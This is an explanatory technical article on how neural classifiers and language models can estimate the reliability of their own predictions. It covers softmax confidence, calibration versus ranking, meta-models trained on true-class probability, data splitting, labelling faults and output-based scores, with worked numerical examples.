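# How a Neural Classifier Can Judge Its Own Reliability from Its Input, Output, Context and Internal Activations

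## What a classifier's self-assessment is and what it can draw on

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may sort camera images of traffic signs by type or skin photographs by diagnosis. A language model also acts as a classifier when it picks an option in a multiple-choice question. All classifiers make mistakes, and the label alone doesn't show whether it is correct. Engineers therefore often add a second output to each prediction, a score that indicates how far a user can rely on it. Canal, Leung and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment*, call this second output a self-assessment and distinguish it from the prediction. Separate software can compute the score, partly from measurements that the network never received, so self-assessment doesn't require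 the network to introspect. The network being judged is the base classifier, and any measurable quantity used to compute the score is a signal.

### From an image to a probability

An example classifier sorts images of traffic signs into three classes: 30 km/h limit, 80 km/h limit and stop sign. The image enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. The numbers that the inner layers compute are the network's activations; in language models, researchers usually call them hidden states. The last inner layer produces a list of numbers called the feature vector. In a real network this list has hundreds or thousands of entries, but in this example it has three, and for one image they are (2, 1, 0).

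The final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. Each class has its own weights, and its logit is the weighted sum of the features. With weights (1.5, 1, 0) for the 30 limit, (0.5, 1, 0) for the 80 limit and (1, −1, 0) for the stop sign, the logits come to 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function then converts logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

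pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is 64.7, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts a 30 limit. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.844. MSP is the standard baseline score in this field, despite known weaknesses.

A language model follows the same steps, but its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) asked 14 chat models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, and took the softmax probability of that letter as the MSP.

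### Why the top probability is not the chance of being right

The softmax probability of 0.844 may differ from the actual chance that the prediction is correct. Doubling all three logits, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the softmax probability to 0.980. Doubling the logits for every image would leave the predicted labels, and so the accuracy, unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get a high probability on the training images, but one still has to check whether 0.844 matches the success rate on new images.

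Studies of older image classifiers mostly found overconfidence, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer designs tended to be underconfident on familiar data. It compared older and newer designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, labelled 86.2% of images correctly, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly, with a gap of 3.8 points. On ImageNet-V2, a set of somewhat different photographs, the gap shrank for the newer designs and grew for the older ones. A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every confidence score, would therefore make some models' scores more accurate and others' less accurate.

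When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has usually settled on an option by the time the model produces the answer letter. The letter merely copies that conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) measured this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On a test of commonsense questions, the model answered 80.5% correctly, with an average gap of 16.8 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy to 83.8% but reduced the gap only to 14.8 points. Training directly on the right letters, with no reasoning, gave 81.3% accuracy and a gap of 6.0 points.

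Asking the model to state its confidence in words does not solve this problem. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest.

### Four places to look for evidence

If the top probability is unreliable on its own, a classifier can assess a prediction's reliability using four sources: the input, its output, its activations, and the context. Context means information about the situation of use that is not part of the item being classified.

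Suppose the image in the example above shows a speed-limit sign in fog. Low contrast or blurred edges in the input can reveal the fog directly. The probability may not reflect it, because a washed-out 8 can resemble a 3 closely enough to produce a large logit. But image quality alone does not show whether this particular classifier works well in fog, or which signs it confuses. The output is more informative on these points because the runner-up is the 80 limit, at 0.114. The doubt is therefore mainly between two speed limits, which a driver-assistance system may treat quite differently from doubt about a stop sign.

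Activations can carry information that the output has lost. Changing the feature vector from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 9) leaves the logits and probabilities unchanged, because every class gives the third feature a weight of zero. But if that feature never exceeded 1 on the training images, this image is unusual in a way that only the activations show. Real networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but whenever there are more features than classes, many feature vectors produce the same logits.

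Context is information that the single image does not contain. For example, the classifier may have labelled all the preceding frames, taken as the car approached, as an 80 limit. The car's GPS position may show that it has left the country whose signs the classifier learned. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built a self-assessment that uses context for German traffic signs. They took 1,307 series of images, each taken as a car approached a sign, and added rain, haze, darkness, a dirty or steamed-up lens and other defects. Their score uses those conditions and the earlier frames, including the share of frames whose label agrees with the current result. It treats the classifier as a black box, so it does not use the activations.

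The same division works for a language model that answers from a retrieved document. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, the options are France, the United States and Canada, and a search has returned a document stating that Ali lives in Paris. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024), from which this example is adapted, counts such a document as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient. The model may well give France a very high probability with or without that sentence, so the output could easily fail to show the gap that a check of the document finds. The question, which is the input here, has a different weakness, since it does not specify which Ali is meant. The hidden states may differ between an answer based on the document and one based on a general association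 between Paris and France, even when the answer letter has the same probability.

Checking the document is not enough by itself either. Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the document was insufficient. A system that rejected every answer based on an insufficient document would reject these correct answers too. When they combined the document check with the model's confidence, the share of given answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

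How much the activations add is less settled. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026), detectors using weaker signals, such as token probabilities or attention patterns, were right in a third to a half of the cases where the hidden-state detector was wrong. Combining signals could therefore help, although the best combination used three of the four signals and gained nothing from the fourth. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares six confidence signals. A probe, meaning a small model trained to read a property from a network's activations, had the smallest calibration error in raw form, but output-based signals generally did better after a standard correction. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little across questions once the baseline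 included question difficulty, though they could still separate a right from a wrong answer to the same question. A fair test therefore compares error detection before and after adding hidden states to a baseline that already combines the other signals, as *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does.

A self-assessment that draws on several of these sources is multimodal in the sense that it combines several kinds of evidence about one prediction. The word more often describes a classifier that takes both images and text as input. That is a separate property, since an image-and-text classifier can assess itself from its top probability alone, and an image-only classifier can use all four sources.

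Canal and colleagues write the self-assessment as a function, s = g(x, z, ŷ), where x is the input, z an intermediate result of the network (activations, logits or probabilities) and ŷ the predicted label. The MSP is the special case in which g uses only the probabilities and returns the largest. The formula has no separate argument for context, but it is simple to add one, c, which gives s = g(x, z, ŷ, c).

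### Ranking, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

People want three things from such a score, and papers often conflate them. The first is ranking, also called failure prediction or failure detection, which requires wrong predictions to score lower than right ones. The second is calibration, which requires, for example, that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. The third is detecting inputs unlike the training data.

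The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right predictions score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.50. The right prediction scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

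A score can rank predictions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose MSP is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, but every prediction scored 0.8 is wrong. Conversely, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and scores every prediction 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so the score is useless for picking out errors. Mapping 0.9 to 1 and 0.8 to 0 fixes the first score, but no mapping can fix the second, because every prediction has the same score.

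Plaut and colleagues found the same separation in real models. Across 14 chat models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83) and ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy had no significant correlation with calibration error. These are old models, but *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 newer ones on 200 questions and also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

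Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from the other two more than it seems to. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label a photograph of an ape breed that was missing from its training data, and mislabel an ordinary photograph of a bear. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the correct prediction, because the breed is new, and accept the wrong one.

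A classifier's own outputs and features also don't reliably reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has the features that separate the two. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training images. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar from familiar pictures was 0.537, barely above chance. The training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

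Progress on one of these jobs does not reliably carry over to another. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), methods that had done well at calibration or at detecting unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily find more errors on ordinary medical images, and none consistently beat the plain softmax score. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) cites an earlier claim that most calibration techniques make errors harder to find, but argues that suitable techniques can help in certain tasks.

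### Who uses the score, and for what

The simplest way to use the score is to set a threshold. The system accepts predictions that score above it and refuses or refers the rest. This is called selective classification, and the share of predictions accepted is the coverage. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and its 800 highest-scoring predictions include 24 errors. Accepting only those 800 gives 80% coverage and reduces the error rate among accepted predictions from 10% to 3%. However, the system then refuses or refers 200 images, 124 of which the classifier had right.

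Where doubtful cases go depends on the setting. In breast cancer screening, a doubtful image can go to a human expert for a second opinion. Yaldiz and colleagues mention handing the case to a larger model as an alternative to human oversight. In a moving car there is no time to consult anyone, and Groß and colleagues describe a monitor that overrides an uncertain output or takes another countermeasure while the system runs. The score can also trigger an alarm about the conditions of use rather than a single case, for instance when the GPS position shows that the car has left the region the classifier was built for.

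Jaeger and colleagues argue that a threshold needs only a score that ranks predictions well. One can choose the threshold on labelled validation data, without interpreting the score as a probability, so that the system refers, for example, 20% of cases, or so that at most 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong. The threshold may no longer give the intended error rate once conditions change.

Calibration starts to matter when someone uses the score to weigh possible gains against losses. Canal and colleagues imagine a player who can either keep $20 or give it up to open a box that contains $100 or nothing. A classifier predicts, with confidence c, that the box contains the money. Opening it yields $100 × c on average, so it is worthwhile when c is above 20%. (The paper puts the threshold at 25% because it subtracts the $20 from the winning outcome but not from the losing one.) Their main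 point holds with either figure. The confidence has to be accurate near the threshold, and errors elsewhere on the scale do not change the decision.

They work through two less artificial cases, both hypothetical. In the first, a relief worker looks at drone images of a disaster area. For each casualty, the screen shows a predicted injury level and a single confidence value, and the worker decides whether to send medical staff, evacuate the person or do nothing. Because people do not respond to probabilities as textbooks prescribe, Canal and colleagues suggest tuning the displayed value to improve the worker's actual decisions, even if this makes the value less well calibrated.

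In the second case, software makes the decision. A military drone uses the probabilities of all the classes, rather than one score, to choose between following a vehicle and continuing to scan. Following a civilian carries a penalty of 75, and failing to follow an enemy vehicle carries a penalty of 100. If those are the only two possibilities, following has the lower expected penalty once the probability of an enemy vehicle passes 75/175, or about 43%. At 45%, the drone would follow the vehicle even though the classifier's predicted label is "civilian", and an overestimate of three points, from 42% to 45%, would be enough to cause that.

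## Choosing what to predict and collecting the data

The simplest self-assessment is a fixed formula, such as the top softmax probability. A more flexible method learns from past cases. An engineer runs the base classifier on items with known labels, records the signals for each item, and trains a second model, the meta-model, to predict from those signals how well the classifier did. Before training the meta-model, the engineer must choose the number it should predict, called the training target, and the items it should learn from.

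### Right or wrong

The obvious target is 1 if the predicted label was correct and 0 if it was not. With this target, the meta-model learns to estimate the probability that the label is correct. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the meta-model assigns to the actual outcome. If 70% of the images with a certain set of signals get the right label, an output of 0.7 minimizes the loss for those images. The target can be computed from the predicted and true labels alone, so it works even when the classifier returns only a label.

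Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, trained such a meta-model on images alone, without the classifier's probabilities or activations. They deliberately kept the base classifier's accuracy low, at 64.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their reported results look too good. At 70% coverage, meaning that 70% of the images are accepted, a classifier that is right on 64.1% of all images can be right on at most 64.1/70, or 91.5%, of those accepted. The meta-model reportedly reached 91.5%, which would require a perfect ranking, and combining it with the softmax score reportedly gave 92.5%, which is impossible.

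### The probability of the true class

A binary target treats a narrow miss and a large error alike. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposed a graded alternative, the true-class probability (TCP). This is the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the correct class, whichever class it predicted. In the traffic-sign example, the MSP is 0.844 whatever the sign shows, but the TCP is 0.844 if the sign shows 30 and 0.114 if it shows 80.

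A confident error thus has a high MSP but a low TCP. If the TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is right, because no other class can have as high a probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have a probability above 1/K. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With three classes, for example, a prediction with a TCP of 0.4 is right if the other classes have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, but wrong if they have 0.45 and 0.15. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the TCPs of right and wrong predictions.

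However, computing the TCP requires the true label, which nobody has when the system is in use, so the meta-model has to estimate the TCP. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) notes that performance depends on how good this estimate is. Suppose 70% of the images with the same signals and probabilities as the example show a 30 limit and the other 30% show an 80 limit. A meta-model that minimizes squared error will output the average TCP, 0.7 × 0.844 + 0.3 × 0.114 = 0.625. The classifier's chance of being right on these images is 0.7, so a TCP estimate needs calibration before anyone reads it as a probability of being right.

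Corbière and colleagues built a meta-model, ConfidNet, a small five-layer network on top of the classifier's last inner layer. They trained the classifier first, froze it, and then trained ConfidNet to match the TCP. In a second stage, they copied the classifier's feature-extracting layers and adjusted the copy together with ConfidNet. The original stayed frozen, so its predictions did not change. The second stage added one to two points.

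Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for errors (AUPR), which is high when a list of the most suspicious predictions contains most of the errors and few false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the AUPR rose from 45.4% with the MSP to 49.9% with ConfidNet, while the AUROC rose only from 0.915 to 0.921. For a very simple classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUPR rose from 37.7% to 57.4%. Training ConfidNet on the binary target instead of the TCP gave an AUPR of 48.0% on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues suspect that the TCP helps because it carries more information about each item, which matters when errors are scarce.

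These gains did not appear on every dataset. Jaeger and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, it was 14.3% with ConfidNet and 6.2% with the MSP. On microscope images of tissue, ConfidNet did better, with 0.5% against 1.0%. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, ConfidNet was among the methods that did not consistently beat the softmax score.

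More recent work has changed the target. Dividing the TCP by the MSP gives every right prediction a target of exactly 1, but a narrow miss, with 0.44 for the true class and 0.46 for the predicted one, gets 0.96. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *TCP_α*, keep the 1 for right predictions and give wrong ones

p\* / (p̂ + p\* + α)

where p\* is the probability of the true class, p̂ that of the predicted class, and α a penalty of zero or more. Since p\* is smaller than p̂, the target for an error always stays below 1/2.

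They tested this on recognizing ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second pieces of recordings. With plain training, the AUROC was 0.913 for the new target, 0.851 for the TCP and 0.768 for the binary target, compared with 0.836 for the MSP. On a second task, labelling vocal ornaments, the new target again did best (0.958), but the binary target slightly beat the TCP (0.929 against 0.923). The classifier made one error for every eight correct predictions in the first task and one for every two in the second, which fits the view that graded targets help most when errors are rare. The binary target seems the sensible default when there are many hundreds of errors, but with fewer, a graded target is also worth trying.

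### Answers that are partly right

Some outputs are more or less accurate rather than simply right or wrong. Totakura and Chakraborty suggest using the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as the target for a network that outlines objects in an image, and the size of the error as the target for one that predicts a quantity.

With a language model, an engineer can sample ten answers to the same question and use the fraction that are correct as the target. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) compares a probe's predicted rate of correct answers with the actual rate over complete attempts, and finds reasonable agreement. But all answers to a question share one target, so if seven of the ten are right, all ten get 0.7 and the meta-model learns nothing about which three are wrong. This target is suitable for deciding whether to send a question to a larger model, but not for deciding whether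 to accept a particular answer.

### Why the errors should come from new items

Suppose a network is 99.9% accurate on its 50,000 training images. That leaves only 50 errors to learn from, and they are atypical. Training pushes the network to fit every image, so those it still gets wrong tend to be very odd or mislabeled. On 2,000 new images, the same network may be 95% accurate, which gives 100 errors of the kind that will occur in use. Its correct predictions also differ between the two sets, because its probabilities are usually higher on images it has trained on. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) warns that meta-models trained on training-set errors may fail for lack of examples when training accuracy is high.

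Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) had this kind of problem in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, where they trained meta-models on the 1.2 million ImageNet training images and tested them on 50,000 others. The classifier got 83.9% of the test images right. The meta-models' AUROC was 0.52 with a binary target and 0.60 with the true class probability (TCP) as the target. The researchers attribute these low scores to the dominance of correct predictions and the complexity of the images, and they raised the AUROC to 0.74 with a new loss function. Reusing the classifier's training images probably also lowered the scores.

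The ConfidNet experiments seem to suggest the opposite. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) compared training ConfidNet on the classifier's own training set with training it on a held-out 10%. With the simple MNIST classifier, using the held-out set lowered the AUPR from 59.7% to 38.2%. On CIFAR-100, the two were about equal (73.6% and 73.8%).

The number of errors in each set explains much of this. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets. At 97%, 54,000 training images would contain 1,620 errors and 6,000 held-out images only 180. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.6% on the training set and 66.0% on the held-out set, or about 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out ones. So training images can be the better source when the classifier still makes many mistakes on them. Once it has fitted nearly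 all of them, the engineer needs new items and should decide how many to collect based on how many errors they are likely to contain.

It is harder to know which items are new to a language model, because its training text may include popular test questions. Questions written after that text was collected are safer.

### What a hundred errors can teach

The hidden state of a language model is often a list of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe on it has 4,096 weights and a constant. With only 2,000 training items, of which 100 are errors, such a probe can almost always separate right from wrong perfectly on those items, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit in training is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real relationship between the hidden state and the errors.

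An idealized calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the 4,096 numbers vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and right and wrong predictions differ along a single direction, by 2 standard deviations. A probe that used exactly this direction would have an AUROC of 0.92. One simple estimate of the direction is the average vector of the right predictions minus that of the wrong ones. With 100 wrong predictions and 1,900 right ones, each entry of this estimate is off by about 0.10. Over 4,096 entries, these errors form a random vector of length 6.6, more than three times as long as the true difference of 2.

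| Errors in training | Numbers per vector | AUROC on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,096 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.91 |

The last row assumes that the engineer first compresses each vector to 50 numbers and that the compression keeps the useful direction, which it may not. Real activations are correlated, so the loss is often smaller than in this calculation.

With 100 errors, it makes sense to start with a linear model on a few output signals, and to add activations only in compressed form or with a strong penalty on large weights (regularization). Cross-validation within the meta-model's training data can set the strength of the penalty. Larger meta-models, or separate ones for each class, need far more errors. When Singh and colleagues trained one meta-model per class, the AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.791.

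Duplicating the errors also adds no new information, and in the same experiments it lowered the AUROC to 0.817. Putting 20 errors into every training batch of 64 gave an AUROC of 0.995. However, a binary meta-model trained on an artificial mix gives distorted probabilities. If half its training examples are errors but the classifier is 95% accurate in use, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.95 probability that the classifier is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) balances the two outcomes for training but tests its probes at the natural rates.

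### Dividing the data

A full set-up needs four separate sets of labelled items: one to train the base classifier, one to train the meta-model, one to calibrate the meta-model's scores and one to test the result. Calibration needs its own set because the meta-model's scores tend to be too extreme on the items it was trained on. The meta-model's training set should also be used to make choices such as which layer to probe, and to compute the averages used to standardize activations.

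With 50,000 labelled images, an engineer might use 42,000 to train the classifier, 4,000 to train the meta-model, 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the last three sets contain about 200, 100 and 100 errors. Results from tests with fewer errors can be very imprecise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes a test on 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. Hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.243 over surface features of the text, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of robot control, leaves one dataset out of a comparison of failure types because that dataset's smallest types had only 6 to 16 failures each.

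Holding back 8,000 images probably lowers the classifier's accuracy, which is why Corbière and colleagues did not enlarge their held-out set. If accuracy drops from 95.5% to 95.0%, the classifier makes five more errors per thousand predictions, and the meta-model has to make up for those before it brings any benefit. Retraining the classifier on all the images afterwards produces a different network, with different errors and activations, so a probe built for the old one may not work. Nested stacking, which scores each item with a model that did not train on it, can reduce the amount of training data lost. The problem hardly arises with a ready-made language model, since most of the work is labelling.

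Related items have to stay together in either the training set or the test set. Suppose a language model answers a hard question ten times and gets it wrong nine times. If eight of these answers are in the training set and two are in the test set, the meta-model can do well by recognizing the question. The same problem arises with frames showing one traffic sign or scans of one patient. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses 1.77 million hidden states per layer from Llama 3.1 8B, but they come from only 9,120 questions. It therefore tests each probe only on questions outside its training folds.

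The meta-model that reached an AUROC of 0.995 for ragas reached only 0.626 on a second collection of recordings, well below the MSP's 0.806. After further training on 5% of the labelled examples from that collection, it reached 0.982. The meta-model may adapt that fast, but having pieces of the same recording in both the training and test sets could produce the same jump, and only a split by recording can rule this out.

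### When the marking is wrong

Images usually come with labels, but a language model's answers have to be marked, often by a program or another model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists several faults in the automatic marking that produced the training labels for its probes. The marker counted some correct yes/no answers as wrong because they said "true" or "false" instead of "yes" or "no". It also counted answers as wrong when the question was true-or-false but the reference answer was a letter, and when it could not parse the answer.

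Even a few such mistakes make the error labels much less reliable when the classifier is accurate. If 1,900 of 2,000 answers are right, a marker that rejects 2% of the right answers and passes 10% of the wrong ones will label 128 answers as errors, of which 38 (30%) are actually right. If these mistakes are random, even a score that perfectly separates right from wrong answers will have a measured AUROC of only about 0.85. If the classifier were 60% accurate, the same marker would label 744 answers as errors, and only 24 of them would be right.

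Systematic marking mistakes can raise the meta-model's test score. If the marker always rejects a certain answer format, the meta-model can learn to spot the format, and it will score higher on a test that uses the same marker. A marker closely related to the base model may also accept the same false answers, so that the meta-model learns to predict whether the two agree. A person should therefore read a random sample of the answers marked right and, if there are only a hundred or so, all the answers marked wrong.

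### Checklist of data faults

| Fault | How it shows up in the results | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The meta-model learned from the classifier's own training items | Nearly all new predictions get high scores, including the wrong ones | Whether the classifier is about as accurate on the meta-model's training set as on the test set |
| Too few errors for the size of the meta-model | Perfect fit in training, and an AUROC on new items that changes a lot from one random split to the next | Whether the model fits shuffled labels just as well |
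| Related items in both training and test sets | A very high AUROC that drops on new questions, patients or recordings | The result after splitting by group |
| The marker rejects right answers at random | The AUROC stops improving, and many "errors" have high scores | The highest-scoring errors, read by a person |
| The marker rejects a particular format | A model that sees only the length and format of the answer does surprisingly well | The rate of supposed errors for each format |
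| Artificially balanced training data without a correction | Good ranking, but an average score far below the classifier's accuracy | The average score against accuracy at natural rates |
| Choices made on the test set | The advantage shrinks on a fresh sample | A final test set that nobody has used before |
| Training data from a different setting | The meta-model ranks worse than the MSP | A few hundred labelled items from the place of use |
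| Mismatched files or a calculation error | Accuracy among accepted items exceeds overall accuracy divided by coverage | The upper limit at each level of coverage |

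## Signals from the output

Of the sources of evidence about a prediction, the output takes the least extra computation, because the classifier has already produced it. An image classifier's output consists of logits and probabilities. With a language model, one can also ask how confident it is, or repeat the question and compare the answers.

### Scores from one set of logits

In the traffic-sign example, the logits are 4, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Six common scores follow from these numbers:

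| Score | Formula | Value in the example | Sign of a reliable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest pₖ | 0.844 | High |
| Margin | largest pₖ minus second-largest pₖ | 0.730 | High |
| Logit margin | largest zₖ minus second-largest zₖ | 2 | High |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.524 | Low |
| Maximum logit | largest zₖ | 4 | High |
| Energy score | ln Σ exp(zₖ) | 4.17 | High |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 3 (about 1.10) when three classes share it equally. The energy score, which many papers write with the opposite sign, is a smoothed maximum logit. With three classes, it exceeds the maximum logit by at most ln 3.

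All six scores come from the forward pass that produced the label, so they add almost no computation. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) timed a small image classifier at 0.268 milliseconds per image, and computing a score from several signals added 0.008 milliseconds. The scores differ more in the access to the model they require. The maximum logit and the energy score need the raw logits, which nobody can recover from the probabilities because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

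### When the scores disagree

With two classes, the MSP, margin and entropy always rank predictions in the same order. With three, they can produce three different orders:

| Image | Probabilities | MSP | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.04 |

The MSP ranks A, B, C from most to least reliable. The margin ranks them A, C, B because B has a close runner-up. Entropy ranks them B, A, C because the classifier assigns almost no probability to one of the classes for B.

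An accurate classifier gives most images a top probability (MSP) near 1, which leaves little room for MSP and entropy to rank them differently. Gogulapati's classifier, a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network), labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The rank correlation between its MSP and its entropy rounded to 1.000. Their AUROCs were 0.9230 and 0.9233, a difference that could be due to chance.

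The raw-logit scores more often rank images differently than the MSP does. Suppose a second image has logits of 5, 4.5 and 1. Its MSP is only 0.615, because the two speed-limit classes are nearly tied, yet its maximum logit (5) and energy score (5.49) are both higher than those of the first image. The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so the overall size of the logits cancels out. That size may reflect how strongly an image displays familiar features of any kind, which could help to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is little help in deciding which of two familiar classes is correct.

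Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared five scores for detecting errors. They used four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer for each of four image collections. The average AUROC was 0.876 for the MSP, 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.870 for entropy, 0.804 for the maximum logit and 0.784 for the energy score. They attribute the weak energy result to the briefly trained final layers, which leave the scale of the logits uncalibrated.

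The raw scores don't reliably outperform the MSP on unfamiliar inputs either. Jaeger and colleagues found that using the maximum logit instead raised the average error rate among accepted wildlife photographs from 6.2% to 9.0%. When they added unfamiliar photographs from another collection to a CIFAR-100 classifier's test, the maximum logit lowered the rate from 32.1% to 27.0%, but it raised the rate slightly when they added pictures of house numbers. In Kalita and Singh's tests of 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score and the MSP were almost equally good at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers (0.889 and 0.890).

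### Why the MSP is hard to beat

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the standard baseline. The MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on film review sentiment. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that ranks predictions exactly as entropy does, and its results were close to the MSP's.

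The MSP works well because it equals the chance of being right when the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that the predicted class is correct for 60% of all images with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and that the highest probability matches the accuracy for every other set of probabilities too. Then no other score computed from the probabilities can rank predictions better, and the right order in the table above would be A, B, C. Real classifiers don't meet this condition exactly, but cross-entropy training pushes them towards it. To outperform the MSP, a score has to correct a distortion in the probabilities or use information that they lack.

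Kalita and Singh tested a popular source of new information, how much a prediction changes when the image is altered slightly. They rotated each image by two degrees, brightened it, blurred it slightly and made three other mild changes. Their score combined how often the label stayed the same with how little the top probability changed. The score had an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

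Their explanation starts from the logit margin, the gap between the logits of the top two classes. A label can flip only if the change moves the logits far enough to close that gap. The output already contains the margin, so the test adds information only if, at the same margin, the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones. They grouped images by margin and found that the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

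Averaging the probabilities over several versions of an image worked better than counting flips. With mirror images and two-pixel shifts, the average reached 0.939 on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for the plain MSP. However, averaging needs a forward pass for each version, and on another set of 13 networks it only matched the MSP, at 0.865.

Older benchmarks also show that the MSP is a strong competitor. None of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested consistently beat the softmax baseline, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* reports the same result.

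### How the MSP fails

The MSP is hard to beat for ranking predictions, but some errors still get very high scores. Gogulapati's classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Only 8 were among the 5,000 images with the highest MSP, but 98 were among the top 8,000 and 283 among the top 9,000. Rejecting the 1,000 images with the lowest MSP would therefore leave 40% of the errors. No MSP threshold can catch the most confident errors without rejecting thousands of correct predictions.

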